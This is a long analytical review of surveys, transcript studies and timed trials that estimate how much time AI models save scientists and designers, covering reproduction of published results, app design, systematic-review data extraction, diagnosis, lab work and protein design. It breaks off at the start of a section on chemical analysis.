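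OpenAI asked survey participants to estimate how many times as long the same amount of work, at the same quality, would take without AI. The average answer was 1.9, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). That corresponds to a time saving of 47%.

The figure averages estimates for eight kinds of research work. They range from 1.35 (a 26% time saving) for research administration to 2.83 (a 65% saving) for writing research software, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

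The average speed-up across activities can differ from the speed-up for a whole week's work. Suppose a scientist uses AI for all her work, spending 10 hours a week on software and 30 on administration, and these two estimates are right for her. Without AI, the software would take 28.3 hours and the administration 40.5, so her week's work would take 1.72 times as long. The simple average of the two estimates is 2.09.

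OpenAI's question is clearer than most because it fixes the amount and quality of the work, but it is still counterfactual, and respondents could count extra tasks. Respondents were also unusually keen on AI, having applied to a programme that gave them free access to OpenAI's best models and then volunteered for a survey about AI. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, 许 (2026) quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the reported gains because people, especially AI enthusiasts, judge their own productivity badly.

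### How much of the saving goes on checking

In the Google survey, 89% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of the time saved checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter, Codreanu told Hall. A scientist who reports saving seven hours and spends a quarter of them on checks has a net saving of five and a quarter hours, unless she already subtracted the checking time from her answer.

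These percentages also don't measure the average time spent checking. Someone who spends 30% of the saved time on checks counts the same as someone who spends 90%, although the first keeps 70% of the savings and the second only 10%.

The time needed to check and correct output was also the most common complaint in OpenAI's survey. 智东西 reports that 45.4% of respondents named it as a difficulty.

Liao and colleagues also used OpenAI's message records to measure how often scientists followed up on their requests. They counted a *follow-up* when a scientist's next research message in the same conversation, sent within seven days, asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer. On average, scientists followed up on 31.8% of their requests. The rate was 38% for writing and communication and 34% for research software. Within the same type of task, scientists followed up more often when a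 request required more expertise.

The follow-up rate is a poor measure of how long scientists spend checking a model's answers. A physicist who asks for a shorter paragraph has sent a follow-up, even though it took her only ten seconds. If she spends an afternoon rederiving the model's equation on paper, the records show no follow-up. A request without a follow-up may also mean that the scientist gave up on the model and did the work herself.

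### What happens to the hours saved

Scientists in the Google survey put most of the time they saved back into research. This doesn't always produce results sooner, because the extra work can pile up at the next stage. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Around 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

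Suppose a laboratory develops four hypotheses a month and tests all four. With AI, it develops ten in the same hours but can test only five. Its scientists could truthfully report developing hypotheses 2.5 times as fast and saving 60% of the time on each one. But the laboratory would get only 25% more results, and its backlog would grow by five hypotheses a month.

The backlog may still be useful if the scientists can pick the best five of the ten hypotheses. If the extra hypotheses are mostly weak, sorting through them takes up some of the time AI saved. The survey measured how many scientists have a growing backlog, but it doesn't show which of these is happening. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists reported a shift towards safer questions.

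OpenAI's respondents could name up to three limits on their research. Limited time or staffing was the most common answer (51.8%), even though respondents believed on average that AI had nearly halved the time their work took. Limited funding (43.8%) and difficulty validating or reproducing results (25.5%) came next.

### What scientists use the models for

To study usage without reading people's research, Anthropic had a language model label each session with a scientific field and a task. The researchers kept only the labels. They came from SciNet, a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks that also estimates how much time scientists spend on each. The Korean summary *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) compares those estimates with use of Claude and of Claude Code, the company's coding agent:

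| Type of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |

Writing made up twice as large a share of scientists' Claude use as of their research time, while data gathering made up less than half as large a share. Much data gathering requires somebody to be in a laboratory or with a patient, which probably explains most of the gap. *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the researchers Anthropic surveyed ranked data gathering and developing ideas among the activities most important to their results. Any time Claude saves may therefore come largely from steps that matter less to those results.

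However, a share of sessions doesn't measure the share of time spent, let alone time saved, because one session can last two minutes and another all day. The labels also contain errors. When Anthropic tested the labelling on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, the model chose the correct field in 83% and the correct task in 69%. Figures for broad groups such as data analysis are more reliable than those for single tasks.

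Outsiders can rarely check such records. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a few laboratories hold most of the data and that their published analyses often address questions the laboratories chose themselves. Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of its usage data but collected the data itself. The research institute Ai2 has gone further and released more than 250,000 queries to its own scientific tools, along with records of what users clicked. Ai2 describes the data in *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?*, which notes that reports from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI share only totals and averages.

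Usage figures also go out of date quickly. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), the share of surveyed quantitative social scientists who regularly used coding agents rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. If new users benefit less than early users did, the average time saved per user will fall even though the tools are just as good.

### Projections of faster research

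Anthropic also used an economic model to estimate how much AI could accelerate research. In one scenario, scientists make full use of what AI can already do, and it takes over 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). Research output then rises to 2.02 times its former level in statistics and 1.96 times in computer science. In a more extreme scenario, AI automates every step that isn't physical, and output in these fields rises 15- to 16-fold.

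Nobody has observed gains of this size, and Anthropic presents the results as scenarios rather than forecasts. The scenarios depend on assumptions about what AI could do if everyone used it fully, whereas the sessions show what scientists did with Claude. Language models also produced the scores for how well AI can handle each task.

If AI took over 38% of the hours in a study and needed no supervision, scientists could complete 1/0.62 = 1.61 times as many studies in the same time. If checking AI's work took a quarter of the saved hours, the net saving would be 28.5% and the gain would fall to 1.40. A 16-fold gain would leave scientists with only about 6% of the original hours per study, so even a little checking would reduce it sharply. In biology and chemistry, laboratory work limits the gain, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes.

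OpenAI asked its respondents to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimate how long it would take with AI. Of the 250 who answered, 97.6% expected it sooner. Half expected it to take four to seven years, a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.5 times. Mathematicians and statisticians were the most optimistic, with 31% expecting the discovery within three years, compared with 10% of engineers. These answers reflect how scientists feel about AI's prospects and don't show that any discovery has come sooner.

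### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Researchers can have a model estimate how much time users saved from their conversations, instead of asking the users. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) did this for Anthropic in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, using 100,000 conversations from all kinds of work, not only science. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long the task would take a professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI.

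For example, Claude estimated that developing certain teaching materials would take four and a half hours by hand, while users had done it in 11 minutes, a saving of 1 − 11/270, or 96%. Across all the conversations, the tasks would have taken an average of about 90 minutes without AI, and the estimated saving was about 80%. The saving was only 20% for checking diagnostic images, probably because experts already do this quickly.

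#### How the researchers checked the estimates

Tamkin and McCrory first changed the wording of their instructions, for example by asking about a "skilled professional" instead of an "employee with appropriate skills". On 1,800 conversations, estimates from the different wordings had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. The estimates are therefore stable across wordings, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

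They also compared time estimates with the working time developers had recorded on 1,000 software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the time from only each task's title and description. The developers, who knew the project, had also made forecasts.

| Estimates from | Correlation of rankings with actual times | Correlation of log times |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
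| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Tamkin and McCrory describe Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers'. That is fair for ranking tasks from short to long, but the gap is much wider on the logarithmic scale, which also reflects how much longer one task is than another.

Neither correlation would show whether every estimate was double the true time. Claude tended to overestimate, especially on short tasks, which inflates the estimated savings. If a task takes 30 minutes by hand and 15 with AI, the saving is 50%, but if Claude puts the manual time at 60 minutes, the saving appears to be 75%. The comparison also covered only software tasks and only the time without AI, so it didn't test whether Claude correctly judged how long users had spent working with it.

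#### What a transcript leaves out

Conversation records leave out work done after the conversation ends. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes in a conversation, the saving appears to be 80%. If the user then spends 27 minutes checking and correcting the result, the task has taken 45 minutes and the true saving is 50%. Users may also return to the same task in another conversation, or discard the answer and start again by hand.

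The baseline is especially a problem for experts. Claude estimated how long a competent professional would need, but a statistician who has run the same test hundreds of times may be far faster. The method would then overstate how much time she saves, even if every estimate were accurate.

Tamkin and McCrory say their figures probably overstate the gains, and note that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, such as 56%, 26% or 14%, and in one case a slowdown. METR likewise treated its transcript estimates as an upper limit. The method is more useful for comparing tasks or groups of users. For example, OpenAI estimated the amount of human work involved in each request that scientists made in June and July 2026. In each field, nearly 7% of requests from the heaviest fifth of users were for tasks that would take a person four hours or more, compared with 3.5% of requests from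 everyone else.

### Surveys of AI developers' own staff

People who build AI models often use the newest tools, so their answers may show what other researchers can expect later. But much of their work is programming, where scientists also report the largest time savings, so their answers may instead reflect work that suits AI unusually well.

The team behind the model *Atria Dawn* collected 769 task records from 56 participants, and logs of their agents' actions. The finding that about a third of tasks were infeasible without AI appears to rest on only about 455 of these records. It also covers only completed tasks, so it leaves out time lost when someone worked with an agent and then gave up. According to the records, agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people made most of the final decisions. The records don't include an estimate of the time saved.

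Larger claims about staff productivity come with less detail. 新智元 reports second-hand that an unreleased Anthropic model made employees who tried it 12 times as productive. Nobody can interpret this figure without knowing how many employees answered and whether they were judging speed, output or value. These measures can differ widely, as they did in METR's survey.

### Why the figures don't fit on one scale

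Google's respondents reported saving seven hours a week, while OpenAI's reported that their work would take nearly twice as long without AI. These results look contradictory. If AI made all of someone's work 1.9 times as fast, they could do 76 hours of work in a 40-hour week, saving 36 hours.

Both could still be right. If a scientist uses AI for only eight of her 40 hours, a speed-up of 1.9 on that work saves her about seven hours. To convert a multiplier into hours a week, one has to know how much of the week it applies to. The other figures depend on similar assumptions:

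| Reported figure | Assumption about a 40-hour week | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times as long without AI (OpenAI survey) | AI helps with all 40 hours | 36 |
| 1.9 times as long without AI (OpenAI survey) | AI helps with 8 hours | 7.2 |
| 80% saving per task (Tamkin and McCrory) | 2 hours spent on tasks with Claude | 8 |
| AI takes over 38% of research hours (Anthropic scenario) | All 40 hours are research | 15.2 |
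| AI takes over 38% of research hours (Anthropic scenario) | 14.6 hours are research | 5.6 |

The first three rows start from a week worked with AI, and the last two from a week worked without it. The 14.6 hours come from SciNet's estimate that scientists spend 63.4% of their time on work other than research, such as teaching and reviewing. 新智元 translated the 38% into nearly two days of a five-day week, which assumes that scientists do nothing but research. Using SciNet's estimate, the 38% comes to less than one day.

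Averaging scientists' multipliers before converting them to time savings can also overstate the savings. If one scientist reports a multiplier of 1 and another reports 2.8, the average is 1.9, which corresponds to a saving of 47%. But the first scientist saves no time and the second saves 64%, so their average saving is 32%. Researchers should convert each person's answer before taking the average.

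None of these studies compares AI with a human collaborator. A biologist who says an analysis would take twice as long "without AI" may be imagining doing it alone or asking a statistician colleague for help, as she used to. If she is imagining help, the hours she reports leave out the statistician's. A survey could make the comparison clear by asking who would have helped, how many hours that person would have spent, and how long the biologist would have waited for them.

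## What have timed trials found in scientific and design work?

Surveys ask scientists to imagine working without a model, whereas a trial can time work done with and without one. Only a few trials have done this with professionals in research or design. Most used tasks that take minutes or hours, and compared working with a model to working alone. The two most informative trials are from 2026. One covered re-running the analyses behind published papers, and the other covered editing the screens of an app.

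### Reproducing published results

Re-running the code behind a published result can take hours because old code may need software versions that are hard to install or may refer to folders that existed only on the original researcher's computer.

Nadgir and colleagues timed this work in a trial published in June 2026. They picked one target result from each of ten award-winning machine-learning papers and ten social science papers. Some targets were simple, such as the number of conversations in a training data set, while others required the evaluators to run a model or fit a regression.

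Five evaluators each attempted ten papers, five with a GPT-5.4 agent and five with only ordinary web search. Of the 20 papers, ten had two evaluators and ten had three, for a total of 50 sessions. In the sessions with the agent, the evaluator gave it the paper, a link to the code and a standard set of instructions, which told it not to change the scientific logic of the code, and to stop and ask for help after two or three failed attempts to fix the same error.

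Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long (95% interval roughly 1.6 to 2.8), a time saving of 53%.

The way sessions were timed could make the estimated ratio too low or too high. Five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour cap. If each would have taken six hours, the ratio would rise to about 2.4. However, sessions could also end without success. No attempt at one paper produced a usable result, yet no session with the agent reached the cap, so at least one session with the agent failed early and its short time counted in the agent's favour. If that session lasted an hour and the analysis had counted it as three, the ratio would fall to about 2.0.

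At least one attempt matched the published target for 18 of the 20 papers, but Nadgir and colleagues did not assess whether people reached correct results more often with or without the agent.

#### Where the agent helped

The agent helped mainly by getting the code to run. After each session with it, the evaluators recorded where it had been useful. They listed setting up the software in all 25 sessions, running the code in 23 and finding the main scripts in 20.

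An AI-assisted review of the session logs found that the agent met 114 obstacles and failed to resolve 2, while people working alone met 60 and failed to resolve 11. On 39 occasions, the agent and a person met the same type of obstacle in the same paper. The agent recovered better in 11, the person did in 6, and the other 22 were ties.

In six of the 25 sessions with the agent, the evaluator had to do more than start it. Usually a hint or clarification was enough, but once the agent made major errors, and once it spent a long time on the wrong approach before stopping to ask.

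#### How far the result extends

The trial's evaluators were its own authors, and its papers were easier to reproduce than most. Each paper had to have freely available data, code in Python or R, and an estimated computing time of less than 45 minutes. Prize-winning papers may also be better documented than others. On a messier project, the agent might save more hours because there is more to repair, or fewer because it fails more often.

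Someone who reproduces a result by hand also learns how the analysis works, and Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that their trial does not measure this benefit. A doctoral student who wants to build on the code might later have to spend some of the saved time reading it.

By contrast, ChatGPT saved teams no time on the same kind of work in the 2024 experiment in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. The 2026 agent could install software and run the papers' code by itself, and the papers used in the 2024 experiment needed less of the set-up work that a model could speed up.

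### Editing the design of an app

Figma makes software for designing app and website screens. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* reports a September 2026 trial of its tool Figma Make. Figma employees designed the trial and wrote the paper, and an outside research firm, MeasuringU, recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

The participants were fifty product designers and fifty product managers, all with at least two years of experience in their role. Product managers decide what a product should do, and those in this sample used Figma less often than the designers. Half of each group worked with Figma Make, while the other half edited the design by hand.

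Everyone started from the same design for a social media app and tried to match pictures of the finished screens. The first task was to turn a light colour scheme into a dark one, and the second was to add an option to a settings menu. The third and hardest was to build a comment panel that opens when somebody clicks an icon. The table gives the estimated difference in time when using Figma Make, in minutes and seconds.

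| Task | Designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|
| Dark colour scheme | 1:21 slower (not significant) | 3:13 faster (not significant) |
| Settings menu | 1:10 faster (not significant) | 4:34 faster |
| Comment panel | 7:41 faster | 15:00 faster |
| All three | 7:30 faster (17%) | 22:46 faster (35%) |

The designers' 17% is much less certain than the product managers' 35%. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and its margin of error ranges from almost no saving to about 15 minutes. The paper describes the designers' overall saving as not significant in its discussion. A second analysis estimated the saving at about three minutes, or 8%, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence supports a saving for designers on the comment panel but not on the two shorter tasks.

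The times include only people who finished, which matters most for product managers on the comment panel. Only 56% of them finished, and the tool raised their chance of finishing by 38 percentage points. This implies that about 19 of the 25 product managers with the tool finished, compared with about 9 of the 25 without it. The tool may therefore have saved a typical product manager more than 15 minutes.

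#### What the trial suggests about expertise

Without the tool, product managers took about 26 minutes longer than designers over the three tasks. With it, they took four or five minutes longer than designers who worked without it. The tool therefore made up for most of the product managers' lack of practice with the software.

The designers had less time to save, since each of the two shorter tasks took them about eight minutes on average. A designer who knows where to click may add a menu option as quickly as she can describe it in a prompt. Participants with the tool sent about three prompts for each of the shorter tasks and five for the comment panel.

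Product managers, who saved the most time in this trial, also rated the tasks 1.4 points easier on a seven-point scale when they had the tool. Designers' ratings hardly changed.

#### How much to trust a company's own trial

Figma has an interest in showing that its tool saves time, but some features of the trial reduce this concern. The outside firm ran the sessions, and the paper reports the weak result for designers as well as the average. The results also include the delays that occurred when the tool failed to produce an editable design.

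The choice of tasks is harder to judge because every participant received a picture of the correct answer, whereas a working designer usually has to find out what the client wants and revise the design after feedback. The trial doesn't measure whether Figma Make would shorten that work. It also has no blind assessment of quality. Of the participants with the tool, 20% said their designs were much better than what they could have made outside the study, compared with 2% of those without it, but this is their own opinion.

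### Extracting data from papers

A *systematic review* gathers the studies on a question and combines their results. Reviewers copy details from each study, such as the number of patients, into a common form. This work seems well suited to a language model because much of it is repetitive and another person can check the entries against the text.

In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) timed five experienced reviewers in Japan, four doctors and a pharmacist. Each processed four English-language papers about mpox, an infectious disease, for a total of 20 sessions. In 9 sessions, the reviewer received a Japanese summary written by OpenAI's o3 model. In the other 11, the reviewer read the paper without AI but could use translation software.

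The average time was 27.5 minutes with the model and 34.5 without it. After adjusting for differences between reviewers and papers, the saving was 7.9 minutes, or about 23%, but the data are consistent with anything from 4% more time to 50% less. A specialist who did not know which sessions had used the model judged every answer correct, both with and without it.

The model helped with only part of the timed work, since reviewers still had to download the paper, assess it and propose a clinical response themselves. If summarising took 15 of the 34.5 minutes, a saving of 7.9 minutes would mean the model roughly halved the time for that step. The software gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, roughly half the length of an average paper. A better set-up might save more time, although experienced reviewers who already know where to look in a paper have less to gain.

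A larger study, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), used real reviews instead of a set exercise. It compared two ways of extracting data from 63 studies for six ongoing reviews. In one, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person checked them, while in the other, people did all the work. The versions of Claude ranged from 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet, so all were old by the time the study appeared.

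The method with Claude took a median of 41 minutes less per study and was at least as accurate (91.0% of items correct, compared with 89.0%). Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%. The assessors who judged accuracy did not know which method had produced the data. The time result is weaker, because the researchers found it hard to track working time consistently. The saving is also hard to interpret without knowing how long the task takes without Claude, since 41 minutes is about a third of a two-hour task but about two-thirds of a one-hour task.

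In systematic reviews, one person commonly extracts the data and a second person checks them. A model that extracts the data for a human checker therefore does work that a colleague would otherwise do. The study is thus closer than most to having a human collaborator baseline, although it was not designed to measure the value of a colleague's help.

These studies and the trial of clinical research coordinators, who extracted data from trial protocols, together suggest that models from before 2026 saved experienced people a moderate share of the time this kind of work takes, without an obvious loss of accuracy.

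*AISSISTANT* (2025) reports a much larger saving from a tool for writing review and perspective papers in data science. Five users with advanced degrees in the field took 34 minutes with the tool and 99 minutes by hand, a saving of 66%. But the researchers were testing their own tool, and five users are too few to estimate how much time other scientists would save. A draft that takes 34 minutes may also need hours of revision before a journal would accept it.

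### Reading and judging

Models seem to save less time when most of the work is reading something carefully and making a judgement about it.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a trial published in 2024, in which 50 doctors suggested diagnoses from written descriptions of patients. Doctors with a language model spent an average of 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 seconds for doctors who had only the usual reference sources. This 8% saving was not statistically significant. Median scores for diagnostic reasoning were also close, at 76% with the model and 74% without it.

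*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) found no clear time saving either. Before engineers build a system, they write a document that says what it has to do. In a *requirements inspection*, someone checks this document for wording that could mislead the engineers. For example, a requirement that a pump "stop quickly" could mean within one second or ten.

In this crossover experiment, participants took about as long with ChatGPT as without it. They were about five minutes faster in their second session than in their first, though this difference could be due to chance. The study also measured how well people found faulty wording and judged whether it was harmful. According to its subtitle, ChatGPT had a negative effect on inspection.

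The model may have saved little time in these two trials because people still had to read the whole case or document to judge its suggestions. An engineer given a list of ten suspicious sentences has to check each one, and must read the rest of the document to find out what the list missed. Both trials used chatbots. An agent that could look up a patient's earlier test results or simulate the pump might save more time, because it would do work that people would otherwise have to do themselves.

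### Experts working outside their field

The most dramatic result came from one of the oldest models. In *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025), 64 junior ophthalmologists (eye doctors) had two weeks to complete a project on identifying cataracts automatically. Half could use ChatGPT-3.5, and both groups had minimal help from engineers.

| | With ChatGPT-3.5 | Without it |
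|---|---|---|
| Completed the project | 28 of 32 (87.5%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| Completed it without assistance | 22 of 32 | 1 of 32 |

The group with ChatGPT also finished the project faster, but the trial can't give a reliable estimate of the typical time saving because most doctors in the other group never finished.

These doctors had little technical expertise in AI. ChatGPT supplied some of the knowledge they lacked, which may explain why a weak model had such a large effect. An experienced machine-learning engineer might have finished the same project in a few days and gained far less from ChatGPT.

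The trial had no group in which each doctor worked closely with an engineer, so it is early evidence that a model can help professionals complete unfamiliar work when no such colleague is available.

The researchers also tested whether the doctors had learned anything. After a two-week break, 41.2% of the successful participants from the ChatGPT group completed a new project without a language model. This suggests that some had gained lasting skills, although the figure covers only people who had succeeded the first time. In a survey, 42.6% of participants said they feared repeating information without understanding it, and 40.4% worried about lazy thinking.

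### Novices in the laboratory

ChatGPT-3.5 helped the doctors with work they could do on a computer. In physical laboratory work, newer models made much less difference.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on a series of difficult tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The trial had too few successes to show whether language models moderately helped or moderately harmed performance.

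The trial found no significant differences in completion time except on one task, where the difference was about six days. Participants could work on several tasks at once, so the completion dates reflect their overall progress, not the hours they spent on each task.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored. Analyzing all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

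During the trial, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that it had. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Videos can show how to handle equipment, which is hard to learn from written instructions.

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller study with ten novices, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who could try again if they failed. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, and a fourth succeeded on the second. The paper reports that three of the five people with only the internet succeeded in total, but its description of the second attempts implies that only two did.

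A specialist also helped participants in both groups when they were stuck. The study recorded whether people succeeded but not how long they took, so it can't be used to estimate time savings, even for novices.

Neither study shows how much time a model saves an experienced biologist, who already knows how to handle the equipment and is more likely to use a model to plan experiments or analyse data.

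### Comparing the results

The table brings together the main trials. A result marked "uncertain" was not statistically significant.

| Work | People | Model | Time with the model | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing published results | 5 data scientists | GPT-5.4 agent | 53% less | Correctness not compared |
| App design | 50 product managers | Figma Make | 35% less | Many more finished the hardest task |
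| App design | 50 designers | Figma Make | 17% less, or 8% in a second analysis (uncertain) | No clear change in how many finished |
| Extracting data from papers | 5 experienced reviewers | o3 | 23% less (uncertain) | All answers correct either way |
| Writing research papers | 5 data scientists | AISSISTANT | 66% less | Users found the tool easy to use |
| Diagnosing written cases | 50 doctors | A model from 2024 or earlier | 8% less (uncertain) | Similar scores |
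| A first medical AI project | 64 junior eye doctors | ChatGPT-3.5 | Less, but no reliable figure | 87.5% finished, compared with 25% |
| Laboratory tasks | 153 novices | Models from mid-2025 | Six days sooner on one task | 5.2% finished, compared with 6.6% |

People doing work they were trained for tend to save a larger share of their time on longer tasks. They saved 8% on medical cases that took about nine minutes by hand, and roughly a quarter on two tasks that took about half an hour (extracting data from a paper and, for designers, building the comment panel). The largest savings came on tasks that could take well over an hour, including 66% on papers that took 99 minutes to write by hand and 40% on protocols that took research coordinators 150 minutes.

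This pattern fits the idea that instructing a model and checking its work take a fixed amount of time. The evidence is only suggestive, because the trials also used different models and different kinds of people.

The two largest savings, 66% and 53%, also come from studies with only five participants. The design trial had 100 participants and found smaller savings, especially among the specialists. The larger figures could still be right, since a GPT-5.4 agent can do far more than a 2024 chatbot, but they need confirmation from larger groups of outsiders.

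Expertise also affects whether the tools help people finish a task, as well as how much time they save. For designers, Figma Make mainly changed how long the hardest task took. For product managers, it also changed whether they finished. For the eye doctors, the main effect was on whether they finished.

### Fields without a timed comparison

There are many examples of mathematicians working successfully with AI, but little evidence about how much time it saves them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system from Google DeepMind that a small number of professional mathematicians used in their own research to search the literature, run numerical experiments and find proofs. Some made new discoveries, while others found it less helpful. These examples show that the system can contribute to research, but we can't estimate from selected successes how much time it would save a typical mathematician.

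*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) describes a way to measure time in one part of mathematics. Participants translated proofs into a form that a computer can check, with AI tools in one week and without them in the other, in random order. The researchers used screen recordings to add up the time spent on each problem across all sessions. However, the participants started from problems chosen for the study. Timing a search for a new proof is much harder, because problems that look similar may take anywhere from an afternoon to years.

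Some studies of working scientists measure outcomes other than time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 34,340 manuscripts that scientists had posted online. It tested whether sending authors AI-written feedback affected their revisions and their later use of AI. The experiment shows that a trial can reach tens of thousands of scientists. It did not record how long they worked, but researchers could add a question about working hours to a similar trial.

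In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study on climate change, 13 scientists worked with an AI assistant and then estimated how much faster it had made them. The survey offered no option between no speed-up and "2x–3x faster", so a scientist who finished in two hours instead of three, a speed-up of 1.5x, could not have reported it accurately.

No published trial seems to have timed working chemists or chip designers with and without a language model. Results from other fields are only a rough guide. A chemist's data analysis may resemble the work in the reproduction trial, but her lab work doesn't. Software trials may be relevant to chip designers, who write much of their design as code, but chip designers may spend much more of the saved time on checking than programmers do, because a manufactured chip is harder to correct than a program.

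The trials also provide little evidence about how much time models save experts on longer projects. When trials timed people on work they were trained for, each task usually took no more than a few hours. The two trials that lasted weeks involved doctors new to AI research and people new to the laboratory. A trial could fill this gap by having experienced chemists work for a month on comparable projects, some with a model and some without, and having independent chemists check the results.

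## What can be learned by comparing the model alone with human experts?

Researchers can give the same task to a model and to experts separately, rather than having the experts use the model, and then compare the time, cost and quality of the work. Fish compared GPT-5.5 Pro with a PhD student in this way.

The main advantage of this comparison is that researchers can reuse the human results. Once a few experts have done a task, every new model can attempt it within days of its release. Collecting the human results is still expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

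Some of these comparisons measure quality but not time. In one by Cai and colleagues, protein-design experts averaged 0.70 out of 1 at choosing the best of several finished designs, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.90.

### From a model's success to an expert's saving

An expert who hands a task to a model still has to explain the task, check the output, and repair or redo it if it is wrong. The saving is what remains:

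hours saved = hours by hand − (instructing + checking + repairing)

Suppose a task takes ten hours by hand. Instructing the model takes the expert one hour and checking its output takes two. One output in four is so bad that the expert has to do the whole task by hand, at the full ten hours. On average, the expert spends

1 + 2 + ¼ × 10 = 5.5 hours

which is a saving of 45%. A report that the model completed the task by itself three times out of four might suggest a saving of 100% in those three cases. It is really 70%, and in the fourth case the expert loses three hours.

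With the same three hours of instructing and checking, the saving depends on the success rate as follows:

| Model succeeds | Expert's average hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 70% |
| 90% | 4 | 60% |
| 75% | 5.5 | 45% |
| 50% | 8 | 20% |
| 30% | 10 | 0% |

Researchers can measure the model's success rate by testing it separately, and they get the ten hours by timing the experts on the task. They don't measure the other three quantities, which are the time a scientist would spend writing instructions, checking the model's work and repairing it. In these studies, the researchers write the instructions once for everybody, check answers against a key, and repair nothing. Scientists in Google's survey reported that checking alone can use up much of the time saved.

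The expert could also run the model again instead of redoing the task by hand. If a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first and takes another two hours to check, the average time falls to 3 + ¼ × (2 + ¼ × 10), or about 4.1 hours. But if the model fails every time for the same reason, the second attempt wastes two hours, and the average rises to six. It therefore helps to know whether a model fails at random or always on the same tasks.

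All of this assumes that the expert notices every bad output. If she misses one in five, she redoes fewer tasks by hand and her average drops to five hours. She appears to save more time, but one result in twenty is wrong.

Testing the model alone can also make it look less useful than it is. A model might fail at a task every time because the written task doesn't mention that one detector was faulty, but an expert could include that in her instructions and save seven hours. The comparison best predicts how much time an expert will save when the written task contains everything the model needs, the output is quick to check, and the people who provided the human times resemble the expert who will use the model.

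### Protein design

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes two comparisons from August 2026. One involved *minibinders*, small proteins that attach to a target protein. Designing a minibinder is an early step in developing some kinds of drugs.

Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 designed proteins in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, using specialised programs and receiving no scientific guidance after the first prompt. Two outside companies made and tested the designs. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. When a 48-hour session covered many targets at once, 22.6% of Opus 4.8's designs and 26.7% of Mythos Preview's bound. When Mythos Preview had a separate session for each target, 35.1% of its designs bound. Anthropic puts the typical success rate at 10% to 15%, based on a public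 database.

The human reference for time is much vaguer. Anthropic writes that the job has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target, but nobody timed specialists on these 15 proteins. It notes that newer design programs have shortened the work, though experts still often need days or weeks to run them. Dividing "weeks" by 24 hours would therefore not give a measured speed-up. The instructions were about 30,000 tokens long (roughly 20,000 words). Anthropic doesn't report how long they took to write, but it has published them, so other laboratories could reuse them.

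The success rates imply a saving in the number of laboratory tests, though testing still takes weeks whoever designs the proteins. A team that wants ten working binders would have to test about 80 designs at the typical success rate of 12.5%, but only about 28 at Mythos Preview's rate of 35.1%. This comparison is loose because the typical rate comes from other projects with other targets. The closest comparison is for a protein called RBX1, for which Adaptyv Bio, one of the testing companies, had run a design competition. Mythos Preview succeeded with 40% of its designs, compared with 3.7% for the entrants, whose skill may have varied widely. None of the model's 90 designs for one large bacterial protein were confirmed to bind to it.

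### Chemical analysis

The other comparison concerned a routine check of whether a compound is what the chemist meant to make, and how pure it is. Chemists use two instruments for this. *NMR* produces peaks that show how the hydrogen atoms in a molecule are arranged, and *LC-MS* separates a sample into its components and measures the mass of their molecules.

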